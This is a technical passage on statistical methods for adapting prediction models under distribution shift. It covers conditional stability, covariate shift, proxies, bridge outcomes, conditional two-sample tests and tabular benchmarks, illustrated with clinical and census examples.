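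All three papers combine the two methods as Morrison and colleagues do for error estimates, with the imputed equation in place of the modelled loss. The estimated coefficients are therefore doubly robust, meaning that either the weights or the imputation models may be wrong, but not both. Double robustness does not protect against a failure of the stability assumption. In Zhao and Wang's simulations, every method became more biased as the distribution of A given X and Y differed more between populations, even with a correct model for the weights.

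They also tried the method on 7,919 White British participants in the UK Biobank. The outcome was body mass index, the kept covariates were energy intake and sex, and the missing covariate was a genetic risk score. The source was 4,928 people under 65, and the target was 2,991 people aged 65 or over, whose scores the researchers hid. They could then compare each estimate with the coefficient from the hidden data.

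| Method | Coefficient of the genetic score |
|---|---|
| Regression using the target's hidden scores | 1.016 |
| Source regression, unadjusted | 1.202 |
| Weighting alone | 1.203 |
| Imputation alone | 1.018 |
| Combined | 1.018 |

Weighting alone corrected nothing here, but the combined estimate was accurate because the imputation worked. With two less suitable imputation models, the combined estimate was off by about 0.01, and the estimate from imputation alone was off by about 0.025. This was a fairly easy test of the stability assumption, because both groups came from the same study and had the same ethnicity.

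### Why it conflicts with conditional stability

An analyst might hope to assume both conditional stability and a stable distribution of A given X and Y. But if every combination of A and Y can occur among source patients with the same X, both can hold only if nothing about A and Y has changed for those patients. To see why, consider the ratio

r(a, y) = P_T(a, y | x) / P_S(a, y | x)

We can split each joint probability into the probability of a and the probability of y given a. Conditional stability makes the second factors equal, so they cancel:

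r(a, y) = P_T(a | x) / P_S(a | x)

Splitting the other way, into the probability of y and the probability of a given y, and cancelling under the other assumption gives

r(a, y) = P_T(y | x) / P_S(y | x)

The first result shows that r does not depend on y, and the second shows that it does not depend on a. So r is the same for every combination of a and y, and since the probabilities in each population add up to 1, r must equal 1. A and Y therefore have the same joint distribution given X in both populations, which implies covariate shift on X.

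So if the distribution of Y given X has changed, at most one of the two assumptions is true. In the target where A = 1 is rarer, conditional stability holds and m(x) falls from 0.28 to 0.13. The other assumption fails, because the share with A = 1 among patients with a good outcome falls from 86% to 31%. When the disease became rarer but the test worked as before, conditional stability failed. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) reaches an equivalent conclusion for classification: under a mild condition, if both assumptions hold, the ratio of the two populations' densities of X and A depends only on X.

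The step from "depends on neither" to "constant" is an instance of what probability theorists call the intersection property. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys when it holds. One can draw a graph with a dot for each value of A and each value of Y, joining two dots if those values can occur together. The property holds if this graph is connected, even if some combinations never occur. When A and Y are both yes-or-no variables, the property can fail only if each determines the other. With a perfect test, for example, the disease is certain after a positive result and absent after a negative one, so both assumptions hold however common the disease is.

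A nearly perfect test comes close to this exception. Suppose a test is right for 99% of patients with the disease and 99% of those without it, and the disease rate falls from 50% to 20%. The risk after a positive result falls only from 99% to 96%, and the risk after a negative result falls from 1% to 0.3%. Both assumptions are nearly true, although m(x) has fallen by 30 points. When a covariate is as weakly informative as the one in our example, the analyst has to choose between the two assumptions.

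The direction of causation is the best guide to which relation to assume stable. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) credits Schölkopf and colleagues with the observation that covariate shift suits predicting effects from their causes, while label shift suits predicting causes from their effects. In the cardiac arrest study of Li and colleagues, blood pH precedes the neurological outcome, which favours conditional stability over a stable distribution of pH given the outcome. For a diagnostic test, a stable distribution of results given disease status is usually more plausible.

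### Stable measurement of the outcome

If the target lacks outcomes, a covariate that measures the outcome can partly take their place. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, divides the kept covariates into a measurement Z and a context C, and assumes that

P_T(Z | Y, C) = P_S(Z | Y, C)

In Choi's main example, Y is a pollutant's concentration as measured by an expensive reference instrument, Z is the readings from cheap sensors, and C is the weather. Pollution and weather may both change, but the sensors should respond to a given concentration in given weather as they did before. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) makes an equivalent assumption and points out that it allows a disease to cause more severe symptoms in children and older people than in other adults, provided that the pattern within each age group stays the same.

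The equation resembles the one for A given X and Y, but the target records both Z and C, so it can reveal changes in the outcome. In the target, the readings follow

P_T(z | c) = Σ_y P_S(z | y, c) · P_T(y | c)

The target's covariates give the left side and the source gives the first factor on the right, so the only unknown is the target's distribution of outcomes in each context. Suppose a test Z is recorded in both populations and is positive for 85.7% of patients with the disease and 50% of those without it, and that 54.6% of target patients in our group test positive. If p is the share with the disease, then 0.857p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.546, which gives p = 0.13. Bayes' rule gives the same risks of 20% and 4% as reweighting did. Full source records and the target's covariates are therefore enough to adapt the predictor to a population in which Y given X has changed.

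The missing covariate A does no harm here if it affects the test only through the disease. If A becomes rarer or more common, the test results will show the effect on the disease rate. But if A also affects the test directly, a change in A can alter the distribution of Z given Y and C. Choi describes a version of this problem in which the analyst groups the weather into four categories. If the mix of temperatures within a category changes, the typical sensor response may change too, even though the sensors are the same.

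#### When the measurements reveal the outcomes

The method works only if different distributions of outcomes produce different distributions of readings. A test that is equally likely to be positive with or without the disease gives no information about how common the disease is. A yes-or-no test also cannot determine how common each of three grades of disease is, because the share of positive results gives one equation for two unknowns.

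*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) introduced this restriction as "sparse joint shift". Its example is a company whose customers start leaving more often in some states and less often in others, while customers who leave in a given state have the same other characteristics as before. The paper doesn't assume that the analyst knows which covariates belong to the context, so the identification condition is stricter. The remaining covariates must distinguish the outcomes under every allowed choice of context, which is impossible if more than half of the covariates may shift.

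Even when the condition holds, a weak measurement gives an imprecise answer. In our example, the two positive rates differ by only 36 points, so an error of 1 point in the share testing positive becomes an error of almost 3 points in the disease rate. With 1,000 target patients, the estimate of 13% has a standard error of about 4 points. Choi calculates how a noisy sensor affects prediction intervals with 2,000 target readings. If the analyst estimates both the mean and the variance of the outcome in the target, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes cover only 83.9%, even if the two populations are identical. Estimating only the mean gives 89.9%.

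The assumption also cannot be tested from the readings. Suppose source outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1. In the target, the readings average 2 with the same variance as in the source. Under stable measurement, the outcomes must have risen by 2 on average, and the best prediction at a reading of z is z/2 + 1. Under covariate shift on X, the best prediction is still z/2, and the outcomes have risen by 1 on average. As Choi shows, both explanations fit the target's readings exactly.

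#### Results on air quality data

Choi tested the method on 7,344 hourly records of carbon monoxide, with five cheap sensors and four weather categories. In one experiment, the target was a selection of records based on weather and pollution, which keeps the measurement relation stable by design. The others used real differences between periods. The figures are the shares of target outcomes that fell inside intervals meant to cover 90%:

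| Source and target | No adjustment | Covariate shift weights | Stable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by weather and pollution | 86.1% | 88.5% | 90.1% |
| Weekdays to weekends | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| Spring to autumn | 75.1% | 73.3% | 70.8% |
| Spring 2004 to spring 2005 | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% |

The method worked when the assumption held by construction, though its intervals were about 13% longer than those from covariate shift weights. It failed badly over longer periods, and from spring to autumn it did worse than no adjustment. According to the dataset's documentation, the sensors drifted. Choi notes that changes within the weather categories, a poor model or limited overlap could also explain the failures. These results are a reason for caution about assuming stability in less mechanical measurements, such as a doctor's notes, which might seem less likely to be stable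 than an instrument's physics.

### Proxies for a variable that shifts

Some covariates are informative about a cause of the outcome rather than the outcome itself. If that cause is A, such a proxy can supply what conditional stability lacks, which is the distribution of A in the target. Let W be a crude bedside test for A, recorded in both populations and positive for 80% of our patients with A = 1 and 30% of those with A = 0. Suppose that 35% of the target patients test positive. If q is the share with A = 1, then 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.35, so q = 0.10 and

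m_T(x) = 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.13

This narrows the range 0.10–0.40 to a single number without any outcomes or records of A from the target. It requires conditional stability and a stable distribution of W given X and A. The second condition is plausible when A produces W in the same way everywhere, and fails if the target's staff perform the test differently.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, study a harder problem, in which even the source does not record the variable that shifts. They call it U. One solution is to use several source populations. Suppose that A in our example were such a variable and that two source hospitals recorded only W and the outcome:

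| Population | Share with A = 1 (hidden) | W positive | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source hospital | 60% | 60% | 28% |
| Second source hospital | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| Target | 10% | 35% | Unknown |

Between the two hospitals, the rate of good outcomes rises by 12 points as the share of positive tests rises by 20. A line through the two points gives

good outcomes = 0.6 × (share with W positive) − 0.08

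At 35%, the line correctly gives 13%. Equivalently, we can assign 0.52 to each positive test and −0.08 to each negative one, and average these values over the target's tests. Tsai and colleagues call such an assignment a bridge function. The average is correct for every mixture of patients with A = 1 and A = 0, so the analyst does not need to estimate how common A is. The individual values are not predictions for individual patients, since no patient has a −8% chance of a good outcome.

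The method also requires that the populations differ only in the distribution of U, so that people with the same U have the same distribution of covariates, proxies and outcomes everywhere. Every value of U in the target must also occur in the sources. The target data must include the proxy, which must be related to the other covariates only through U. If U has k possible values, the analyst needs at least k source populations that differ enough in their mix of U, and a proxy with at least k values. For a continuous U, no finite number of source populations is enough in general, although the method still worked well with two in the team's experiments.

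A single source can be enough if the data from both populations also include a "concept" through which the covariates relate to the outcome. For example, X might be a knee X-ray, Y might be the severity of disease, and the concept might be the clinical features visible in the X-ray. U could be demographic differences between hospitals' patients, and the proxy could be the patients' medical history. The covariates and concept together must also vary enough with U, a requirement known as completeness.

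These methods plausibly suit two hospitals that treat and examine patients identically but serve different communities. If the hospitals also differ in their scanners or treatments, the population affects X or Y directly and the assumption fails. The assumption is stricter than conditional stability, which would allow the distribution of X given U to change, with U in the role of A.

Real proxies may also be too crude to distinguish every value of U. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of drones from several manufacturers, where U is build quality and the proxy is an inspector's rough grade. They group the values of U that lead to the same distribution of grades. The source manufacturers then need to differ enough only in their mix of these groups, so fewer manufacturers may be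 needed. However, the grades must capture the differences in quality that affect how the drones fly, and the analyst cannot test this directly. If the inspector gives sturdy and fragile drones the same grade, and a new manufacturer makes more fragile ones, the grades will not show the change.

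## What target data can and cannot check

To check a stability assumption directly, an analyst needs data on every variable in it from both populations. Conditional stability involves X, A and Y, but no target record contains A, so nobody can verify it there, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst can test covariate shift on X directly, but only once the target has outcomes.

### Before outcomes arrive

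With only X from the target, an analyst can check overlap on X and see how the mix of patients differs, but can't test either assumption. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, for classifiers that return a set of plausible outcomes for each person. They construct two target populations with the same distribution of X. In one region of X, a certain outcome is equally common in both populations, but in another region it occurs in only one of them. The analyst can't tell the two populations apart from X, however many records are collected, so any method must treat them alike. Sets large enough to be reliable in one population are then needlessly large in the other.

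Estimates of accuracy have the same problem. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), an analyst can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy from source records and the target's X if and only if the assumptions about the shift determine the target's distribution of Y given X. The earlier diagnostic test was positive for 54.6% of target patients, which is consistent with two different disease rates. If covariate shift holds, 40% of those who test positive and 10% of the others have the disease, or 26% overall. If instead the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, 13% have it.

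Software that monitors a deployed model often has only X to work with. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that briefly retrains part of a model to contradict its original predictions on new records while remaining accurate on source records with known outcomes. If this is unusually easy, the new records probably differ from the source, and the monitor raises an alarm. On harmful shifts in 14 datasets, it matched or outperformed 15 other methods. But suppose A = 1 became rarer among our patients while their ages and heart rhythms stayed the same. Their chance of a good outcome would fall from 28% to 13%, and no monitor that has only X for the new patients could detect the change, because their records would look like the old ones.

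### What outcomes can settle

Once the target has outcomes, we can test covariate shift on X in our group by comparing the observed rate with 28%. To reject covariate shift four times out of five, the hospital would need about 60 outcomes if the true rate were 13%, and about 1,700 if it were 25%.

Outcomes can refute conditional stability but never confirm it. Suppose that 13% of the target patients do well. Conditional stability explains this if 10% of them have A = 1. But the rate would also be 13% if 60% had A = 1, as in the source, and the chances of a good outcome had changed to 15% with A = 1 and 10% without it:

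0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

A rate of 28% is consistent with covariate shift on X, but it does not show whether conditional stability holds. The full regression may be unchanged, or it may have changed to 30% and 25%, as in the target where A matters less.

For every possible rate, we can imagine a target in which A makes no difference, so patients with A = 1 do well as often as other patients. Conditional stability would then be false, because A does make a difference in the source, but the records of X and Y would be the same. A larger sample of outcomes cannot exclude this possibility.

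A rate of 5%, by contrast, refutes conditional stability, because it lies below the possible range of 10% to 40%. The hospital needs enough outcomes to be sure that the true rate is below 10%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, 5 or fewer good outcomes among 100 patients would occur about 6% of the time, but 20 or fewer among 400 would occur less than once in a thousand times. The refutation also assumes overlap, meaning that every value of A among the target patients also occurs in the source. If some patients had values of A that never occur there, they would have to make up at least half of the group to bring the rate down to 5%, even if none of them did well.

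The range is a weak test when A strongly affects the outcome. In the cardiac arrest study, some combination of a slow response, a large dose of epinephrine and a low blood pH may leave source patients with almost no chance of a good outcome. The lower limit would then be near zero, so even the rates of 3% to 4% in the Asian registries could not refute conditional stability. Li and colleagues point out that those rates are consistent with the assumption, but this consistency is therefore little evidence for it.

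More detailed outcomes make the test stronger. Under conditional stability, the target's whole distribution of Y given X must be a mixture of the source's distributions at each value of A. Suppose the hospital records three outcomes, with these frequencies in the source:

| | Full recovery | Disability | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| A = 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Under conditional stability, if 13% of the target patients recover fully, then 10% have A = 1 and 11% should survive with a disability. If 18% survive with a disability instead, that would require 80% to have A = 1. Conditional stability is compatible with either the 13% or the 18% alone, but not with both.

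### What each kind of record adds

The table assumes overlap, and samples large enough for random error not to matter.

| Target data | What the analyst can test | Is m_T identified? |
|---|---|---|
| X only | Neither assumption | Only under covariate shift on X; conditional stability gives a range |
| X and Y | Covariate shift on X directly; conditional stability by refutation only | Yes, without either assumption |
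| X and A, no outcomes | Whether the distribution of A given X is stable; neither assumption by itself | Under either assumption, but the answers may differ |
| Separate samples of (X, Y) and (X, A) | Covariate shift on X directly; conditional stability by a consistency check | Yes, without either assumption |
| X, A and Y together | Both assumptions directly | Yes, and so is the target's full regression |

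#### A sample of A without outcomes

Even a small sample of A can be valuable. Suppose staff look up A for 200 randomly chosen target patients in our group and find that 20 have A = 1. Under conditional stability, we can then estimate m_T(x) as 0.13, rather than knowing only that it lies between 0.10 and 0.40, without any target outcomes. The share with A = 1 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which adds only 0.6 points to the error in m_T(x) because each point in the share changes m_T(x) by 0.3 points. If the source rates come from 1,000 patients, their sampling error brings the total to about 1.5 points. Following 200 target patients until their outcomes were known would give a standard error of about 2.4 points and might take months, although it would not require conditional stability.

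The sample also shows whether the two assumptions are compatible. Conditional stability now predicts 13% and covariate shift on X predicts 28%, so at least one is false, but only outcomes can show which.

The staff must choose patients at random from those with the same X. If doctors measure blood pH mainly in the patients who look most ill, those measurements will misrepresent the rest. When A includes several variables, the staff must measure every one that matters to the outcome and differs between the populations. *Causal effect on a target population* states the same requirement for the covariates that change a treatment's effect.

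The sample can come from a population other than the target. *Towards a Unified Theory for Semiparametric Data Fusion with Individual-Level Data* (2024) describes a framework in which each data source shares one or more conditional distributions with the target, and different sources can supply different ones. Here the source supplies the distribution of Y given X and A, and a neighbouring hospital could supply the distribution of A given X. That hospital's patients could have quite different outcomes from the target's patients, as long as the distribution of A given X is the same in both groups.

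Published averages may be enough to estimate the target's overall outcome rate. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, assume that the outcome given all the covariates is stable, which is conditional stability when those covariates include A. One of their methods, entropy balancing, weights the source patients as equally as possible while making their weighted averages match the published ones. If the published share of our target group with A = 1 is 10%, each source patient with A = 1 gets a weight of 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The weighted rate of good outcomes is then 13%.

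With more covariates, the method is reliable if either the expected outcome or the logarithm of the true weight is a linear function of the quantities in the report. Sheng and colleagues also offer a more flexible model for the weights and a way to test it. This test compares covariates, so passing it does not support the assumption that outcomes are stable.

#### Separate samples

A hospital might hold outcomes in one database and laboratory results in another, with no way to match the patients. *Improved Methods for Moment Restriction Models with Marginally Incompatible Data Combination* (2018) studies data of this kind, in which two samples share some covariates but each also has a variable that the other lacks. The sample with outcomes identifies m_T directly. The other sample makes a consistency check possible, because under conditional stability

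observed rate = 0.10 + 0.30 × (share with A = 1)

Suppose that 20% of our target patients do well. This rate alone is compatible with conditional stability, because one third of the patients might have A = 1. If the laboratory database shows that only 10% have A = 1, the predicted rate under conditional stability is 13%, not 20%, so conditional stability fails. With 400 patients in each target sample and 1,000 in the source, the 7-point gap between the observed and predicted rates is almost three times its standard error.

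Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. If the observed rate is 13% and the share is 10%, the equation holds exactly. But these two figures would also fit a target in which every patient with A = 1 does well and only about 3% of the others do. They allow f_T(x,1) to be anything from 0 to 1, while f_T(x,0) must be between about 3% and 14%. The check constrains f_T(x,0) much more because 90% of the patients have A = 0. *Partially Linear Models under Data Combination* (2022) deals with the same limitation in regressions, where the data determine only a set of possible coefficients if an analyst cannot merge the outcomes with the covariates.

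This uncertainty does not affect predictions from X in the target today, because the outcomes already identify m_T. It matters if the hospital later starts recording A and wants to use the source's full regression, or if the share of patients with A = 1 changes. Matching even some of the patients would allow a direct test, but a sample of 400 would contain only about 40 with A = 1.

### Testing with many covariates

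An analyst can compare rates among patients who have the same X. With many covariates, or continuous ones, few patients match exactly, so the analyst needs a test of whether the distribution of Y given X is the same in the source and the target at all values of X. If the target also records A, the analyst can add A to the covariates and use the same test to check conditional stability.

Hu and Lei (2020) propose one such test in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*. It requires target outcomes, but the target sample can be much smaller than the source sample. For each record, they estimate how much more likely its outcome is in the source than in the target, given its covariates. They then rank the target records among source records by this estimate, using importance weights to account for the different mix of covariates. The ranks should spread evenly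 if Y given X is the same in both populations, whereas target records tend to rank low if it differs.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that, when X is continuous, no test for a difference in Y given X between two populations can work without further assumptions. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every pair of populations with the same distribution of Y given X, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference. Roughly, this is because the outcome might depend on details of X too fine for any sample to reveal, such as the tenth decimal place of a measurement. If those details were distributed differently in the two populations, Y given X would appear to have changed when it had not.

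Practical tests therefore assume, for example, that the outcome varies smoothly with X or that the analyst can estimate the importance weights accurately. The theorem does not apply when patients fall into a few distinct groups, as in our example, and the hospital can count the outcomes in each group.

*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) compares several tests on simulated data. The paper's own test uses flow matching, which learns a flow that turns random noise into outcomes with the right distribution for given covariates. If the two populations have the same distribution of Y given X, they also have the same flow. The figures below are the percentages of 500 simulations in which each test rejected equality, with 100 covariates, one outcome and 2,000 records from each population. The target false alarm rate is 5%.

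| Test | Mean design, no difference | Mean shifted by 0.2 standard deviations | Spread design, no difference | Spread doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Zhao | 5.6% | 62.4% | 6.4% | 58.4% |
| Diffusion model | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 50.8% |
| Mixture density network | 3.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 26.8% |
| Hu and Lei, linear version | 2.6% | 32.2% | 47.4% | 48.0% |

The linear version of Hu and Lei's test gave a false alarm almost half the time in one design. Hu and Lei had warned that their test's validity can depend on the accuracy of the classifier behind its estimates. With only 5 covariates, the false alarm rate was about 5%, but the test rarely detected the doubled spread. Even the new test missed the small shift in the mean more than a third of the time, though it had more outcomes than many hospitals will have. So a hospital can't conclude that the covariate shift assumption holds just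 because its test does not reject it.

It is more useful to estimate how large the change could be. If 112 of 400 target patients in our group do well, the rate is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 32%. The hospital can then decide whether an error of 4 points would matter. With enough data, the tests may also reject covariate shift because of a change in spread that does not affect the best predictions.

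A hospital that has enough outcomes for a useful test may also have enough to correct the model. Han and colleagues' method needs at least 42 target patients who do well and 42 who do not to be 95% confident that its prediction sets include the true outcome at least 90% of the time in each group. If either group has fewer than 42 patients, the method has to include that group's outcome in every set. If 13% of patients do well, the hospital would have to follow about 320 patients to find 42 who do.

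### When a related outcome seems stable

Target data that lack the outcome of interest may still include something closely related. *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (Lee, Jeon and Yang, 2026) considers two groups of children who attended a federal early childhood programme a few years apart. Researchers recorded the earlier group's mathematics scores in kindergarten but did not follow the later group beyond preschool. Both groups have scores for mathematics, literacy and executive function at the end of preschool. Lee, Jeon and Yang call such measurements bridge outcomes.

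The relation between X and Y can change even if the relation between X and the bridges stays the same, because a bridge can reveal a change in A only if A affects it. Suppose that a cardiac arrest patient's pulse returns before arrival at hospital in half of the cases in our group, regardless of A. If A = 1 becomes rarer, this figure will remain 50% while the rate of good neurological outcomes falls from 28% to 13%.

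Lee, Jeon and Yang therefore treat the link between bridge and outcome as an assumption. In the simplest version, with normally distributed scores, the outcome changes by as many standard deviations as the bridge. If preschool scores are 2 points lower than the source predicts for children with the same X, and the standard deviations given X are 10 for the bridge and 15 for the outcome, kindergarten scores should be 3 points lower. The analyst then sets a limit, K, on any further change in the outcome that the bridges do not reflect. This gives a range of width

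2 · K · σ · (1 − R²)

where σ is the outcome's standard deviation given X and R² is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the bridges explain. With K = 0.3 and R² = 0.5, the range is 4.5 points wide, from about 0.75 to 5.25 points lower. A larger sample would not narrow it, but a bridge that explained more of the outcome would.

With several bridges, the analyst can test whether they all imply the same change. In simulations with three bridges, Lee, Jeon and Yang's test gave false alarms 5.4% of the time. It detected that one bridge departed from the others 19% of the time when the departure was 0.05 standard deviations, 58% at 0.10 and almost 100% at 0.20. An earlier form of the test, which ignored sampling error in the source, gave false alarms 45% of the time. The consistency check for A could also give too many false alarms if the analyst treated the source rates as exact.

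The test has no power against an error that all the bridges share. In another simulation, nothing about the children had changed, but the target's measurements of all three bridges were off by the same amount. Because the bridges agreed, the test rejected only about 5% of the time, however large the error. At the largest error, the method's estimate of the average outcome was off by 0.60 and its range included the true average only a third of the time, even though assuming covariate shift would have been correct.

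Bridges can still be very useful when their link to the outcome holds. In simulations where the bridges and the outcome changed together, assuming covariate shift gave a bias of −3.75, compared with −0.03 for the bridge method. But the researcher has to choose the main bridge on substantive grounds before seeing the results. Without target outcomes, the data cannot show which bridge is best, and a researcher who compared the estimates first could pick the bridge that gave the preferred answer.

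Lee, Jeon and Yang suggest gathering evidence about the link by treating part of the source as a target, hiding its outcomes and comparing them with the predictions. If the source includes several hospitals that record X, A and Y, an analyst can examine conditional stability in a similar way, by fitting the full regression at some of them and checking whether it predicts outcomes equally well at the others. Good results would make conditional stability more plausible, but the target may differ from all of these hospitals in ways that they do not differ from one another.

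## How much the outcome relation moves in real data

Some datasets record the same covariates and outcomes in several populations. Researchers can use them to train a model in one population, apply it in another, and check whether the distribution of Y given X differs between the two. They can also withhold a covariate from the model, then add it back and compare the results.

### An employment model without education

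In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used 2018 US census data to train a random forest to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs. They deliberately left education out of the covariates. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. A new model, trained on West Virginia data with education included, was right for 70% of people in Maryland.

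People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. If this difference in education remains among people who gave the same answers to the other census questions, the gap formula predicts a change in Y given X.

The remedy required education to be recorded in both states' data. If Maryland's data had lacked it, nobody could have used the new model there, even after guessing what was wrong. The next best option would have been a table of education levels among Marylanders at each value of X, which is enough under conditional stability.

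The recovery to 70% is weak evidence for conditional stability. Education helps predict employment within each state, so it could raise accuracy in Maryland even if a degree improved people's job prospects more there than in West Virginia.

### Splitting the fall in accuracy

A fall in accuracy does not by itself show that Y given X has changed, because the target may simply contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. To separate the two causes, Cai and colleagues construct a shared mix of people, in which the frequency of X = x is proportional to

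P_S(x) · P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x))

This is high only for kinds of people who are common in both populations. In the earlier age example, 80% of source patients and 40% of target patients are younger, and the shared mix is 64% younger and 36% older. Suppose that a model's squared error is 0.10 for younger and 0.20 for older patients in the source, as before, but 0.15 and 0.25 in the target. We can then go from source to target in three steps:

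| Mix of ages | Outcomes given age | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.120 |
| Shared | Source | 0.136 |
| Shared | Target | 0.186 |
| Target | Target | 0.210 |

The first and last steps change only the mix of ages and add 0.016 and 0.024. The middle step changes only the outcomes given age (Y given X) and adds 0.050, a little over half the total increase. With many covariates, an analyst can estimate the two middle rows by weighting each sample to resemble the shared mix, using the same kind of classifier that is used to estimate importance weights.

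The remedy to try depends on which step accounts for the fall in accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained one employment model on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, and it was right for 69% of the general population. Much of the fall came from the first step, so they reweighted the training data, and accuracy rose to 80%. Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, reached 66%. Most of its fall came from the last step, which meant that the training data lacked kinds of people found in the general population. Training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the West Virginia study, the middle step was large, which is a reason to look for a missing covariate or to collect outcomes in the target.

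The middle step measures how a change in Y given X affects one model's errors, not the size of the change. For example, in the target where A = 1 is rarer, the middle step for a prediction of 0.28 is −0.066, because the squared error falls even though the prediction is now far too high.

The shared mix also leaves out anyone whose covariates occur in only one population. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measures of change in Y given X have no definite value when such people exist, because only one population has outcomes at those covariate values. They instead pair people in the source with people in the target who have similar covariates, and average the differences between the pairs' outcome distributions. This measure always has a value, but it can be above zero even when covariate shift on X holds. Suppose that people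 of the same age have the same disease risk in both populations, and that this risk rises by 1 point per year of age. If everyone in the target is 8 years older than their counterpart in the source, the pairs will differ by 8 points.

Cai and colleagues also used their decomposition to examine a popular method of domain adaptation, which trains a neural network to represent source and target images so that they are hard to tell apart. Using this method, they trained a model on satellite images from before 2013 and tested how well it predicted land use from 2016 onwards. Compared with ordinary training, less of the fall in accuracy came from differences between the images' representations, but more came from changes in the outcome given the representation, and the method was no better overall. Discarding whatever distinguishes two populations can also discard information about the outcome,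 which is another way of dropping a covariate.

### Benchmarks of tabular data

One employment model with a deliberately hidden covariate cannot show how often Y given X changes. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the same decomposition to five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, changes in Y given X accounted for more than half of the fall, and in 70% they accounted for more than 60% of it. (The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which such changes were the main cause.)

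They also selected seven examples to show a range of patterns:

| Outcome | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from changed Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
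| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last example is artificial. Liu and colleagues sampled mostly younger people for the source and mostly older people for the target, which changes the distribution of a recorded covariate but not the distribution of Y given X. Reassuringly, the decomposition put the share due to a change in Y given X at 0%.

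A changed outcome relation also makes it harder to choose a model. Liu and colleagues tried 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, and fitted a line relating target accuracy to source accuracy. Source accuracy explained 75% and 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the two examples at the bottom of the table, and between 4% and 51% in the other five.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to disagree. Across 15 prediction tasks and 19 kinds of model, they found a linear correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. But they pooled the tasks, and some tasks are harder than others in both populations. That would produce a correlation even if the best model in the source were often not the best in the target. Liu and colleagues looked within each pair of populations, which is closer to the choice an analyst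 has to make.

We can't estimate from either benchmark how often Y given X changes in general. Liu and colleagues' figures describe pairs in which accuracy fell sharply. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a statistically significant gap in accuracy, and they did not try to separate the causes. Their gaps range from 34.5 points, for predicting whether a student at a new school will answer the next question correctly, to 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region. Going from California to Puerto Rico is therefore an unusually severe test for an income model.

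Choosing pairs by their fall in accuracy can also miss large changes. A model that predicts "no good outcome" for all of our patients is right for 72% of them in the source and 87% in the target where A = 1 is rarer. A benchmark built from pairs where accuracy falls would leave this target out.

In some comparisons, the outcome relation hardly changes. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in several standard datasets, such as white men, and applied them to the smallest, such as non-white women. The models made only slightly more errors than the best models trained on the smallest group. Assuming covariate shift on X would have reduced accuracy only slightly in these comparisons.

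### Whether more covariates restore stability

For the income model, Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose outcome relation differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They found large differences among university graduates in business, education and similar occupations. Since this work often depends on communication, they guessed that English proficiency might matter and added it to the covariates from the census survey. With it included, accuracy fell by 2.1 points instead of 10.3, and all 22 algorithms did better in Puerto Rico.

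Adding English proficiency did not noticeably help the same models in South Dakota, so an analyst can't assume that the covariates that are important for one target will be the important ones for the next. The change was also concentrated among certain graduates, so sensitivity analyses that shift everyone's odds by the same factor may mislead.

Reddy and colleagues wanted to explain Nastl and Hardt's earlier finding that models using all available covariates outperform models using only causes of the outcome, even in new populations. They propose that hidden common causes of X and Y differ between populations, and that non-causal covariates can help by acting as proxies for them.

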